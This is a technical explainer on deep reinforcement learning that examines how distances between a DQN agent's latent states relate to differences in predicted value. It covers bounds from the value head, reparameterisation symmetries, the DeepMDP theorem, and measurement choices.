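# Comparing latent distances with value differences to see what a deep reinforcement learning agent has learned

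## What is compared, and the background needed

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent contains a neural network. Many of these networks first turn each observation, such as a video game screen, into a list of internal numbers, then use that list to predict the reward still to come. This prediction is the value of the agent's situation. To study what a trained agent has learned, a researcher can measure the distance between the lists for two situations and compare it with the difference between their predicted values. Repeating this for many pairs shows how closely the distances between lists track the differences in value.

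### States, returns and values

The usual mathematical model for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto describe in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their textbook on reinforcement learning. At each time step $t$, the agent receives a state $S_t$ from its environment and picks an action $A_t$. One step later, it receives a numerical reward $R_{t+1}$ and a new state $S_{t+1}$. The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state and reward, which are fixed, depend only on the current state and action. The state must therefore contain everything about the past that affects the future.

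Many tasks fall into episodes, such as single plays of a game, each of which ends in a terminal state. The agent's aim is to make the return as large as possible on average. The return is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives $k$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^{k-1}$ times as much as the same reward on the next step. With $\gamma = 0$ only the next reward matters, and as $\gamma$ approaches 1 distant rewards count almost in full.

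How much return to expect depends on how the agent will behave, and a policy $\pi$ is a rule that fixes this by assigning a probability to each action in each state. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. An asterisk marks the values under the best possible policy, and these satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

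$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \,\right], \qquad V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a)$$

Here $r$ is the reward for the step and $s'$ is the state it leads to. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in $s'$. An agent that has $Q^*$ can act optimally without any model of its environment, since it only has to pick the action with the highest value.

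For example, an agent might move along a corridor of four cells at positions −1, 0, 1 and 2. Any action in cell 0 gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Any action in another cell gives a reward of 0 and moves the agent one cell towards cell 0. Every policy therefore has the same values. With a discount factor of 0.9, cell 0 has value 1. Cells −1 and 1 are on opposite sides of cell 0, but both are one step away from it, so they have the same value, $0 + 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. Cell 2 is two steps away and has value $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

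### The deep Q-network and its two parts

A table with four entries can hold all the values in the corridor, but tables fail on larger problems. Backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and games played from images have far more possible inputs, since a single greyscale image of 84 by 84 pixels consists of 7,056 numbers (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). A table also has no useful value for a state the agent has never visited. The agent needs generalisation, the use of experience in some states to improve predictions in others.

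The deep Q-network, or DQN, gets this from a neural network instead of the table. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013), in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained the network on seven games for the Atari 2600 console, with screen images as input and changes in the score as reward. A single screen does not show the full situation, such as which way a ball is moving, so they gave the network the last four frames together.

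Training runs in a loop. The agent plays and stores each transition, meaning a state, the action taken, the reward and the next state. It then draws stored transitions at random and computes a target for each:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\theta_{\text{old}}$ denotes the network's weights from earlier in training. If the transition ended the episode, the target $y$ is just $r$. Training then adjusts the current weights $\theta$ slightly to reduce the squared gap $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$.

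The target is partly a prediction too. An error in the predicted value of one state feeds into the targets for the states that lead to it, so a DQN's values can differ from the exact ones. The agent can still play well, because choosing the best action only requires that action's Q-value to be the highest. One can compute exact values for the corridor by hand, but for an Atari game one usually has to use the agent's predictions. A comparison that uses predicted values tests something different from one that uses exact values.

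Mnih and colleagues' network has two convolutional layers, which slide small filters across the image, followed by a fully connected layer of 256 units and a linear output layer. The output layer gives a Q-value for each action (these games have between 4 and 18), so a single pass through the network produces all the Q-values. The agent takes the action with the highest Q-value, except for a fraction of the time, when it picks one at random to explore.

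To compare latent distances with values, investigators split such a network into two parts. The encoder consists of the layers up to and including a chosen hidden layer. Its output for one observation is a vector of activations called the latent state, written $z$. The remaining layers form the value head, which computes Q-values from $z$. If the split comes after the last hidden layer of Mnih and colleagues' network, the latent state has 256 numbers and the value head is a single linear layer. Wang, Miahi and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Properties of Neural Network Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, used latent states of 32 or 640 numbers and a value head with two hidden layers of 64 units each. Ordinary DQN training updates both parts together from the same error, and the investigator chooses where to split them.

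*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a policy-gradient method. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the policy directly and use a learned $V$ only during training, to estimate whether an action turned out better than expected. The network for $V$ may share layers with the policy or be separate, so the agent's values and actions may be computed from different latent states.

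### Two numbers for each pair of states

For two states $s_i$ and $s_j$ with latent states $z_i$ and $z_j$, the latent distance is the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between the two latent vectors, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their corresponding units. The value difference is the absolute difference between the two states' values.

$$d_z(i,j) = \lVert z_i - z_j \rVert_2, \qquad d_v(i,j) = \lvert V(s_i) - V(s_j) \rvert$$

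A DQN produces Q-values, so Wang and colleagues take a state's predicted value to be the largest of them, $V(s) = \max_a Q(s,a)$.

The value difference depends on choices made by the task's designer, such as the discount factor. In the corridor with $\gamma = 0.9$, cells 1 and 2 differ in value by 0.09. With $\gamma = 0.5$ they differ by 0.25, and with $\gamma = 1$ all four cells have value 1, so every value difference is zero although the cells are as distinct as before. The scale of the rewards also matters. During training, Mnih and colleagues clipped the rewards, replacing every positive reward with 1 and every negative reward with −1, so that they could use the same learning rate for all the games. With this clipping, a state just before a 10-point prize and a state just before a 200-point prize can have nearly the same predicted value. A small value difference between them reflects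 the clipping and is not evidence that the agent has failed to tell the prizes apart.

Each pair of states is near or far in latent space and near or far in value, which gives four cases. "Near" and "far" mean closer together or further apart than most other pairs from the same agent.

| | Near in value | Far in value |
|---|---|---|
| **Near in latent space** | The encoder has grouped two states with similar prospects. | The encoder has almost merged two states with different prospects, and a small change in the latent state makes a large change in value. |
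| **Far in latent space** | The encoder keeps apart two states that are worth the same. The difference it preserves may be useful information or clutter. | The encoder has separated two states with different prospects. |

When a latent space places states with very different values close together, it looks like a defect. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) says that in a good latent space, nearby points have similar values, even if the original observations look very different. This helps the agent generalise. If value changes smoothly across the latent space, a new state that lands close to familiar ones gets a sensible value prediction, and the value head has a simpler function to learn.

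Pairs of states that are far apart in latent space but close in value are harder to interpret. A value is one number and a latent state is many, so, as Wang and colleagues observe, two states of similar value may have latent states that are close together or far apart. Suppose that the encoder for the corridor outputs the cell's position. Cells −1 and 1 then have a latent distance of 2 and a value difference of 0, while cells 1 and 2 have a latent distance of 1 and a value difference of 0.09. It would be a mistake to count the first pair as a failure because its latent distance doesn't follow value, since the encoder has recorded a real difference in position that would become useful if the reward moved to cell 2. If the encoder instead separated two views of the same cell that differed only in wall colour, that pair would fall into the same box of the table, but the separation would be much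 harder to justify.

### What a good score leaves open

An agent's score reveals little about how the agent achieved it. For example, earlier work by Delfosse and colleagues found that agents trained on the Atari game Pong rely on the opponent's paddle to place their own. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so the height of its paddle closely tracks the height of the ball. The agents return the ball very well until somebody hides the opponent or changes how it moves.

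Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, looked for the same weakness across 17 Atari games. They altered each game's memory as it ran to produce variations that should be no harder for a person, and often easier. In one version of Pong, the opponent stands still while the ball travels towards the agent. In a version of Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, all the cars have stopped. Every type of agent they tested, including DQN and PPO, scored markedly lower over the whole set of variations than on the original games. To check that the variations were not simply harder, they had 128 people play 15 of the games and one variation of each, and people adapted far better than the agents did. IMPALA, an agent with a more complex network, also scored lower on the variations but still averaged above the human reference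 score.

Looking inside the network does not always show what an agent has learned either. Blüml and colleagues note that in Pong, importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that most influence an agent's choice, pick out the ball and both paddles. A viewer would naturally conclude that the agent is following the ball. The paper's experiments measured scores and did not examine latent states, so the results are a reason to want better ways of inspecting an agent, but they are not evidence that latent distances would have exposed the shortcut.

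Latent distances are more directly relevant to a related concern, memorisation. A network with enough capacity could come close to storing a separate answer for every training observation, as a table does, and on those observations it would score as well as a network that treats similar situations alike. Albers, Suau and Oliehoek (2021), in *Using Bisimulation Metrics to Analyze and Evaluate Latent State Representations*, argue that test performance, even good performance in unfamiliar conditions, does not reveal whether an agent has "actually learned or simply memorized". They give the example of a robot that fights fires in a residential area. If it has learned that house colour is irrelevant, its encoder will map two observations that differ only in house colour to the same latent state. If it has memorised its responses, the two latent states will probably lie apart, even though both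 houses need the same response and the robot's score is the same either way. Coloured maps of latent states can show such grouping, but they do not provide a number for ranking agents.

Two studies measured how latent distance relates to value difference. Albers and colleagues trained small DQNs in simple grid worlds and computed the correlation, over all pairs of states, between latent distance and the difference in exact Q-values. For each pair, they used the action for which the two states' Q-values differ most. Wang and colleagues trained 150 encoders in a maze and scored each one partly by its average ratio of value difference to latent distance. They compared these scores with how well new agents using the frozen encoders learned to reach other goals.

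## What a value head forces on latent distances, and what it leaves free

The value head receives only the latent state, so latent distances and predicted value differences cannot vary independently. Two states with the same latent state must have the same predicted value. When the latent states differ, the head's weights limit how far the predicted values can differ. This limit is easiest to derive for a linear head with one output.

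### A minimum distance between states of different value

A linear head multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds the products to a constant $b$, so $V(s) = w \cdot z + b$, where $w$ is the vector of weights. Subtracting the values of two states cancels the constant:

$$V(s_i) - V(s_j) = w \cdot (z_i - z_j)$$

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the size of a dot product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Hence

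$$d_v(i,j) \le \lVert w \rVert \, d_z(i,j), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad d_z(i,j) \ge \frac{d_v(i,j)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

The difference between two states' values sets a minimum distance between their latent states, but no maximum. For example, if $w$ has length 2, two states whose values differ by 1 must have latent states at least 0.5 apart. If the values are equal, the latent states may coincide or lie arbitrarily far apart.

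A DQN has one weight vector for each action, and the state's value is the largest Q-value. When several numbers change, their maximum changes by no more than the largest individual change, so the same bound holds with the length of the longest weight vector in place of $\lVert w \rVert$.

For a nonlinear head, the Lipschitz constant $L$ takes the place of that length. It is the largest ratio of value difference to latent distance over all pairs of latent states, so $d_v \le L\, d_z$. If the encoder for the four-cell corridor outputs the cell's position, the head must map positions −1, 0, 1 and 2 to values 0.9, 1, 0.9 and 0.81. No linear head can do this, because the values rise and then fall. The largest ratio is 0.1, between cell 0 and either of its neighbours. The ratio for cells −1 and 1 is 0, which the bound allows because $L$ is only an upper limit.

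Many value heads consist of linear layers separated by rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive inputs unchanged and output 0 for negative ones. A ReLU never moves two inputs further apart. To get an upper limit on $L$, one can therefore find the largest factor by which each layer's weight matrix can lengthen a vector, and multiply these factors together. This limit is always finite but may be too large to be useful. A limit of 1,000, for example, allows two latent states 0.001 apart to differ in value by 1. Measuring the ratio on a sample of pairs can instead underestimate $L$, since the sample may not include the pair with the largest ratio.

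On a plot of value difference against latent distance, every pair lies on or below the line through the origin with slope $L$.

### Directions that change no value

With a linear head, one can split the step from one latent state to another into a part parallel to $w$ and a part at right angles to it. Only the parallel part changes the value. If $d_\perp$ is the length of the part at right angles, Pythagoras's theorem gives

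$$d_z^2 = \left(\frac{d_v}{\lVert w \rVert}\right)^2 + d_\perp^2$$

The value difference is thus one component of the latent distance, so the two will agree to some extent in the last hidden layer by construction.

The agreement between latent distances and value differences depends on how widely the latent states spread in directions that don't affect the value. Suppose that the latent states follow a normal distribution with the same spread in every direction, and that the value is the position along one of those directions. This encoder has not organised the latent states around value, yet the value correlation (the correlation, over pairs of states, between latent distance and value difference) is about 0.69 in two dimensions, 0.30 in ten and 0.06 in 256.

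If a DQN's last hidden layer has 256 units and its output layer covers 18 actions, moving a latent state along any of at least 238 independent directions changes no Q-value. Trained latent states may vary little along these directions, though. *The Prevalence of Neural Collapse in Neural Multivariate Regression* (2024) reports that when networks learn to predict numerical targets, their last-layer activations tend to shrink onto the directions spanned by the output weights. With a single target, complete collapse would leave one direction, so the latent distance would equal $d_v / \lVert w \rVert$ for every pair of states. The value correlation would then be exactly 1, whatever the network had learned about its inputs.

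The same paper shows that this collapse does not occur without regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights. Choosing an earlier layer may not avoid the collapse, because Rangamani and Unal (2026), in *Deep Neural Regression Collapse*, also found it in layers before the last. Both papers study networks that learn fixed targets. A DQN's targets shift as it learns, so how far its latent states collapse has to be measured.

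### The same values with different distances

The minimum distance depends on the head's weights, and the network can trade larger activations for smaller weights. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, sets out the general argument. Replace every latent state $z$ by $Dz$, where $D$ is any invertible matrix, and replace the weights $w$ by $(D^{-1})^{\top} w$. Then

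$$\left((D^{-1})^{\top} w\right) \cdot (Dz) = w \cdot z$$

Every prediction stays the same, but the latent distances can change a lot. The same can happen with a nonlinear head, because its first step is usually a linear layer, which can absorb $D^{-1}$ in the same way.

Three latent states are enough to show the effect. Let $A = (0,0)$, $B = (1,0)$ and $C = (0,1)$, with $w = (1,0)$ and no constant. Their values are 0, 1 and 0. Multiplying the second coordinate by 10 moves $C$ to $(0,10)$.

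| Pair | Value difference | Latent distance before | Latent distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ and $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $A$ and $C$ | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| $B$ and $C$ | 1 | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| **Value correlation** | | **0.50** | **−0.50** |

The head stays the same because its weight on the second coordinate is 0. An investigator would report a moderate positive correlation for one network and a moderate negative correlation for the other, although both assign the same value to every state. The average ratio of value difference to latent distance also falls from 0.57 to 0.37, while the largest ratio stays at 1. Wang and colleagues base one of their scores on the average ratio.

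Only some choices of $D$ have this effect. The correlation changes when $D$ stretches some directions more than others. A rotation preserves all distances, and multiplying every coordinate by the same number leaves the correlation unchanged. However, this scaling divides the Lipschitz constant by that number, so raw Lipschitz constants from two networks are hard to compare.

Cain tested such changes on trained image classifiers. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, the original and transformed versions agreed on every prediction, but the cosine similarity between two hidden vectors, which depends on the angle between them, changed by 0.13 on average. Each image kept, on average, a little over eight of its ten nearest neighbours (an overlap of 0.72, measured as shared neighbours divided by all neighbours found before or after the change). A convolutional network for colour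 photographs gave nearly the same overlap. These experiments used cosine similarity and did not involve reinforcement learning, but the algebra is the same for Euclidean distance and a value head.

### Which changes a ReLU network allows

Not every network can produce every $Dz$. If the encoder ends in a ReLU layer, its outputs are never negative, but a rotation could make some of them negative. In *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022) worked out which invertible linear maps one can apply before an activation function and undo after it. For ReLU, these are the maps that reorder the units and multiply each by its own positive number. For sigmoid, only reordering works.

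Godfrey and colleagues checked this on a small image classifier. They transformed the inputs to one ReLU layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers for 50 epochs. Random rotations reduced accuracy much more than random reorderings combined with positive rescalings, as the theory predicts.

Reordering the units changes no distance, but rescaling them does. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) describes the procedure, which multiplies a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and divides its outgoing weights by the same number. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) points out that each unit has its own factor, so a layer of 256 units has 256 independent factors. The change that reversed the correlation in the three-state example is such a rescaling, with factors of 1 and 10, so an ordinary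 ReLU encoder could produce either version.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, list two other ways to change distances in a ReLU network without changing its outputs. One is to add units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. The other is to duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies. They also tried preserving only a classifier's predicted labels, not its exact outputs. They trained a network with 1,024 hidden units on handwritten digits, then altered it until the hidden vectors of 1,024 training images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted label of every training image stayed the same.

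The distances in trained networks may be less arbitrary than these constructions suggest, and Braun and colleagues' own analysis supports this. They described every optimal solution of a two-layer linear network and found that the solutions with the smallest weights all have the same table of similarities between hidden vectors. Requiring the network to withstand random disturbances to its weights also leads to a unique table, but requiring good performance on new data or resistance to input noise does not. If training favours small weights, it may therefore remove much of the freedom in the distances. In a network with one output, however, the smallest-weight solution puts all the hidden vectors on a line, in proportion to the output. Its value correlation is 1 because of the preference for small weights, rather than because it learned something sophisticated about the task.

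A second reply is that scale matters for learning, even when it doesn't affect current predictions. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) argues on these grounds against similarity measures that are unaffected by any invertible linear change. In the three-state example, suppose we freeze the encoder and train a new linear head without a constant. One gradient step on state $C$ changes its predicted value in proportion to the squared length of its latent vector. After the stretch, the same error and learning rate produce a change 100 times as large. A new linear head could represent the same value functions with either encoder, but it would learn some of them at very different speeds.

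The scale of a latent direction can thus carry information about future learning even though the agent's values don't determine it. Training constraints can remove some of this freedom. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) recommends constraints such as fixing the length of every learned vector, so that unevenly rescaled versions of a solution are no longer equally good. The standard DQN objective has no such constraint.

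### Training on rewards and latent transitions

The values discussed so far are the agent's predictions. A stronger result would show that states close together in latent space also have similar true values. Gelada, Kumar and colleagues (2019) proved a result of this kind in *DeepMDP* for encoders trained together with a small model of the environment.

Given a latent state and an action, the model predicts the immediate reward and the next latent state, or a probability distribution over next latent states. Training reduces two losses. The reward loss $L_R$ is the average absolute error of the predicted reward. The transition loss $L_P$ is the average distance between the predicted next latent state and the encoding of the state that actually follows. When outcomes are random, $L_P$ uses the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance one must move probability to turn one distribution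 into the other.

Let $\pi$ be a policy that chooses actions from the latent state, and let $\xi(s)$ be the fraction of time that the agent spends in state $s$ under this policy. The averages in both losses are over the states and actions that occur under $\pi$. Gelada and colleagues' Theorem 2 is then

$$|V^\pi(s_1) - V^\pi(s_2)| \le K_V\, d_z(s_1,s_2) + \frac{L_R + \gamma K_V L_P}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\xi(s_1)} + \frac{1}{\xi(s_2)}\right)$$

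The left side is the difference between the exact values in the real environment. On the right, $K_V$ is a Lipschitz constant for the values of $\pi$ in the latent model, so the first term is the familiar bound. The second term accounts for the model's errors.

The proof moves from the exact value of $s_1$ to the model's value for $s_1$, then to the model's value for $s_2$, and finally to the exact value of $s_2$. The middle step is at most $K_V d_z$. The two outer steps are errors of the model, and the losses limit their average size. The reward error contributes $L_R$ at each time step. An error in the next latent state contributes up to $\gamma K_V L_P$, because $K_V$ converts latent distance into value and the error takes effect one step later. Summing the discounted errors over all future steps gives the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$.

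The average error can be small even if the error is large in a state that the agent rarely visits. The proof therefore bounds the error in a single state $s$ by dividing the average error by $\xi(s)$, the state's share of the visits, which gives the factor $1/\xi(s)$.

When both losses are zero, the second term vanishes, and the encoder cannot give the same latent state to two states that the agent visits if their values under $\pi$ differ. If it did, the model would predict the same future rewards for both and would eventually be wrong about one of them. If $K_V$ is also moderate, states that are merely close in latent space must have similar values.

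For the best policy within the latent model, Gelada and colleagues show that one can take

$$K_V = \frac{K_R}{1-\gamma K_P}, \qquad \text{provided that } K_P < \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

$K_R$ limits how fast the predicted reward changes with latent distance, and $K_P$ limits how far one step can spread two latent states apart. Two states at distance $d$ differ in immediate reward by at most $K_R d$. One step later they are at most $K_P d$ apart, which adds at most $\gamma K_P K_R d$ to the difference in value. Later steps add terms in the same way, and the series sums to $K_R d / (1 - \gamma K_P)$ when $\gamma K_P < 1$. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $K_R = 1$, the constant multiplying $d$ is about 9 if $K_P = 0.9$ and 100 if $K_P = 1$. Once $K_P$ reaches about 1.01, the series diverges and gives no bound.

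Other policies need their own conditions. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) derives a version that also depends on how abruptly the policy changes its actions from one state to the next. Real tasks can easily break such conditions. In Pong, moving the paddle by a few pixels may decide whether it reaches the ball, so value can change steeply between two almost identical screens. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) warns that learned latent spaces may not satisfy such smoothness assumptions, and that physical contact between objects can make the resulting bounds weak. Gelada and colleagues addressed the problem by adding a training penalty for reward and transition models that changed too steeply.

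Even small losses may leave the bound too loose to be useful. If $L_R = L_P = 0.001$, $K_V = 10$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, and two states each account for 1% of the agent's time, the second term of the bound is 218. In Wang and colleagues' maze, where the only reward is 1 at the goal, no two values can differ by more than 1. The theorem is more useful for showing which errors matter than for giving a numerical guarantee about a trained agent.

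The second term is undefined for any state that the agent visits with probability zero. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) point out in *Deep SPI* that this is normal in continuous environments, where every single point has probability zero. Their replacement uses a fixed error $\varepsilon$ instead of the terms with $1/\xi(s)$, and holds with high probability over the states the agent visits. The probability of an exception increases with the losses and decreases as $\varepsilon$ increases.

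The DeepMDP bound is one-sided too. It does not require states of equal value to be close, though training may bring them together anyway. Gelada and colleagues built an environment with four identical circular tracks, in which the agent starts on one at random and cannot switch. The trained encoder mapped corresponding positions on all four tracks to almost the same latent state. They also prove a similar bound for the bisimulation distance, which compares states by their rewards and by where their actions lead.

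### What an ordinary DQN lacks

An ordinary DQN still satisfies $d_v \le L\, d_z$ for its predicted values, because that follows from having a value head at all. To reach exact values, one has to add the prediction error at each of the two states:

$$|V^*(s_i) - V^*(s_j)| \le L\, d_z(i,j) + |V(s_i) - V^*(s_i)| + |V(s_j) - V^*(s_j)|$$

DQN training does not reliably control any of the terms on the right. Its loss does not penalize $L$, so the head may become as steep as necessary to fit the targets. The prediction errors would be small if the two sides of the Bellman optimality equation nearly matched for every state and action, but training reduces the mismatch only on stored transitions and computes the targets with older weights.

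The loss also does not directly train the encoder to preserve anything beyond value. With a linear head, the gradient with respect to the latent state is a multiple of the chosen action's weight vector, so it has no component along directions that leave every Q-value unchanged. Any variation in the latent states along those directions is a by-product of the encoder's initial weights and of changes made to it for other reasons. An ordinary DQN may still learn latent states that predict rewards and transitions well, but its objective does not require this.

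Delgrange and colleagues built a maze in which this kind of freedom harms an agent trained with PPO, which likewise has no reward or transition loss. A random event sends the agent into one of two corridors, much more often the upper than the lower. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns 1 point. Moving up earns a large reward in the upper corridor and a much larger penalty in the lower one. As long as the agent always moves right, the two end cells have equal value.

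PPO's encoder gave both cells the same latent state, which would count as perfect agreement between latent distance and value difference. The agent could then no longer choose different actions in the two cells, and it learned to always move right, with a return of about 4.8. Delgrange and colleagues' method adds the reward and transition losses to PPO and limits how far each update can change the policy. Its encoder gave the cells different latent states, and the agent learned to move up in the upper corridor and right in the lower one, with a return of about 8.

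## Choosing the states, the layer, the distance and the controls

The measured correlation between an ordinary DQN's latent distances and value differences depends on the states compared, the layer used, and the definitions of distance and value. A high correlation may have causes other than training, and each of these needs its own control.

### Which states to compare

In a small environment, one can list every state. Albers and colleagues did this in their grid worlds. *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL* (Halvagal, Lee and Chung, 2026) does the same for a maze where the agent must choose correctly at six forks to reach the goal. A full list avoids sampling error, but some kinds of state may still outnumber others. The maze branches like a tree, so most of its states are deep inside it and dominate any average over pairs. Halvagal and colleagues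 therefore also report results for each depth separately. A full list also includes states that the trained agent rarely enters, where training may have done little to correct its predictions.

Most environments have too many states to list, and the number of pairs grows even faster. 1,000 states make 499,500 pairs, and 10,000 make about 50 million. One option is to sample states with a random policy. Whitney, Agarwal and colleagues (2019) collected 10,000 states of a simulated two-joint arm this way in *Dynamics-Aware Embeddings*. The same sample can be used for several agents because it doesn't depend on the agent under study. However, random actions tend to keep an agent near its starting point. In the same arm task, ordinary random actions reached distant states far less often than random choices among the multi-step movements that Whitney and colleagues' method had learned.

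Recording the agent's own play gives the states on which its success depends, but a skilled agent visits only a narrow range of states. In the four-cell corridor, suppose again that the encoder outputs the cell's position. Over all four cells, the value correlation is about −0.04. If the agent always starts in cell 2, it visits only cells 2, 1 and 0, and over these three the correlation is 0.996. The encoder and the values are the same in both cases, but the agent's path leaves out cell −1, which is two cells away from cell 1 and has the same value.

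When two agents each supply their own states, a difference between their scores may come from the states rather than the encoders. In *Learning Temporally-Consistent Representations for Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, McInroe, Schäfer and Albrecht (2021) avoided this by recording ten episodes of one fully trained agent controlling a simulated walker and passing the same states through the encoders of every method they compared. For a single agent, a reasonable compromise is to start episodes at random points and report results separately for states from its own play and from a random policy's play.

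### Which layer to read

The last hidden layer is the natural first choice because the output layer computes the values directly from it. However, a linear output layer guarantees some agreement between latent distances and value differences. The weakness of early layers is that distances between their activations largely follow distances between the raw inputs. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, found this in image classifiers, most strongly in the shallow layers.

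Halvagal and colleagues recorded every layer of their maze networks, which have two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers of 128 units. In the DQN, states in equivalent places in the maze were more similar than average pairs only in the fully connected layers. In a PPO agent for Pong, states in which the agent chose the same action stood out only near the end of the network. Someone who examined only an early layer would have missed both effects. It is therefore best to report all the layers and decide in advance which one the main conclusion will rest on, since picking the best layer afterwards inflates the result.

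Distances within a layer can depend on whether the investigator reads the activations before or after the ReLU. If a unit has inputs of −5 and −1 in two states, the states differ by 4 on that unit before the ReLU and by 0 after it, and the next layer receives only the values after the ReLU. For agents such as PPO, it also matters whether the policy and the value function share a network. They shared an encoder in Halvagal and colleagues' maze task but had separate networks in their pole-balancing task. A separate policy network plays no part in computing the predicted value, so the bound that links latent distance to value difference does not apply to its latent states.

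### Euclidean or cosine distance

Euclidean distance is the better default for this comparison because it appears in the bounds for value heads. Many studies instead use cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the latent vectors.

Centring the latent states, by subtracting their average from each one, changes their cosine similarities but not the Euclidean distances between them. Suppose that the average latent state in a sample is $(10, 1)$ and that two of the states are $(10, 0)$ and $(10, 2)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.98. After centring they become $(0, -1)$ and $(0, 1)$, with a similarity of −1. Latent states could plausibly share such a large component in practice, because ReLU outputs are never negative. *Learning Distinguishable Representations in Deep Q-Networks for Linear Transfer* (2025) reports that the latent states of a plain DQN were, on average, much more correlated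 with one another than those of a version modified to keep them distinct.

Halvagal and colleagues centred their latent states before computing cosine similarity, and list their reliance on this one measure as a limitation. Even after centring, cosine similarity can hide differences in value. If training has collapsed the latent states onto a single line, any two states on the same side of the average have a similarity of 1, however far apart they are. The measure then shows only whether each state's value is above or below the value at the average latent state.

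One can also divide each unit's activations by their standard deviation. This cancels any unequal rescaling of the units, which a ReLU network can absorb without changing its outputs. But it also makes a unit that barely varies count as much as one that varies widely. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* found that two image classifiers trained from different random starting weights are similar mainly along the directions in which their activations vary most. Standardising may therefore give more weight to the parts of the representation that differ between training runs. If the raw and standardised distances lead to different conclusions, the result depends on the scale of the units.

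### Latent spaces with few dimensions

The number of units in a layer is a poor guide to how many dimensions its latent states occupy. Todorov and Sabatelli (2026), in *Learning in Low-Dimensional Subspaces*, tested how few dimensions an agent needs by inserting a fixed bottleneck between the encoder and the heads:

$$h = B^\top z, \qquad B^\top B = I_k$$

Here $z$ is the encoder's output, and $B$ is a matrix with $k$ orthonormal columns. The heads receive only the $k$ numbers in $h$. On classic control tasks, DQNs with $k = 2$ performed as well as those without a bottleneck, but DQNs with $k = 1$ performed clearly worse. Atari games needed more dimensions, but still few compared with the encoder's 512 units.

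In such a network, the latent state to measure is $h$, because any part of $z$ that $B^\top$ removes cannot affect the value. Two states are never farther apart in $h$ than in $z$, and states that are far apart in $z$ may be close together in $h$.

Todorov and Sabatelli plotted $h$ for Acrobot, a task in which a two-link pendulum must swing its tip above a line. With $k = 2$, the latent states lay on a thin band, and the predicted value changed smoothly along it. With $k = 3$, they stayed close to a two-dimensional structure, and the slight extra thickness was mostly unrelated to value. Two of the choices described above matter more in such a space.

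A straight line between two latent states can cut across a bend in the band. Suppose value rises steadily along an arc that covers 300 degrees of a circle of radius 1. The two ends differ most in value and are 5.24 apart along the arc, but their straight-line distance is only 1, the same as for two states 60 degrees apart on the arc. The value correlation would therefore understate how orderly the arrangement is. One remedy is to link each latent state to its nearest neighbours and measure distance as the shortest route through these links.

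The number of dimensions also affects how much distances vary. If latent states follow a normal distribution with equal spread in every direction, the standard deviation of the distances between them is about 52% of their average in two dimensions but only about 4% in 256. Nearly all pairs in 256 dimensions are about equally far apart, which explains why the value correlation for such states falls as the number of dimensions grows. Raw correlations from narrow and wide layers are not comparable.

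Two layers of equal width may use different numbers of dimensions. Todorov and Sabatelli measured effective rank, an estimate of how many dimensions a set of latent states actively uses. In agents without a bottleneck, it was often much lower than the number of units, although these agents learned successfully. Investigators should therefore report effective rank along with width.

### Which values to compare

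For a DQN, one can compare the two states' largest Q-values or compare their Q-values action by action. Suppose that there are two actions, with Q-values of 1 and 0 in one state and 0 and 1 in another. Both states have a value of 1, so the value difference is 0, yet the best action in one is the worst in the other. Albers and colleagues' measure takes the largest gap over the actions:

$$d_Q(i,j) = \max_a \lvert Q(s_i,a) - Q(s_j,a) \rvert$$

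This gives 1 for the pair. $d_Q$ is never smaller than the difference between the two states' largest Q-values, and it detects when two equally promising states call for different behaviour. It can also be large because of an action that the agent would never take. The largest Q-value is the better choice for research questions about prospects, while $d_Q$ is better for questions about what the agent must keep track of to act well.

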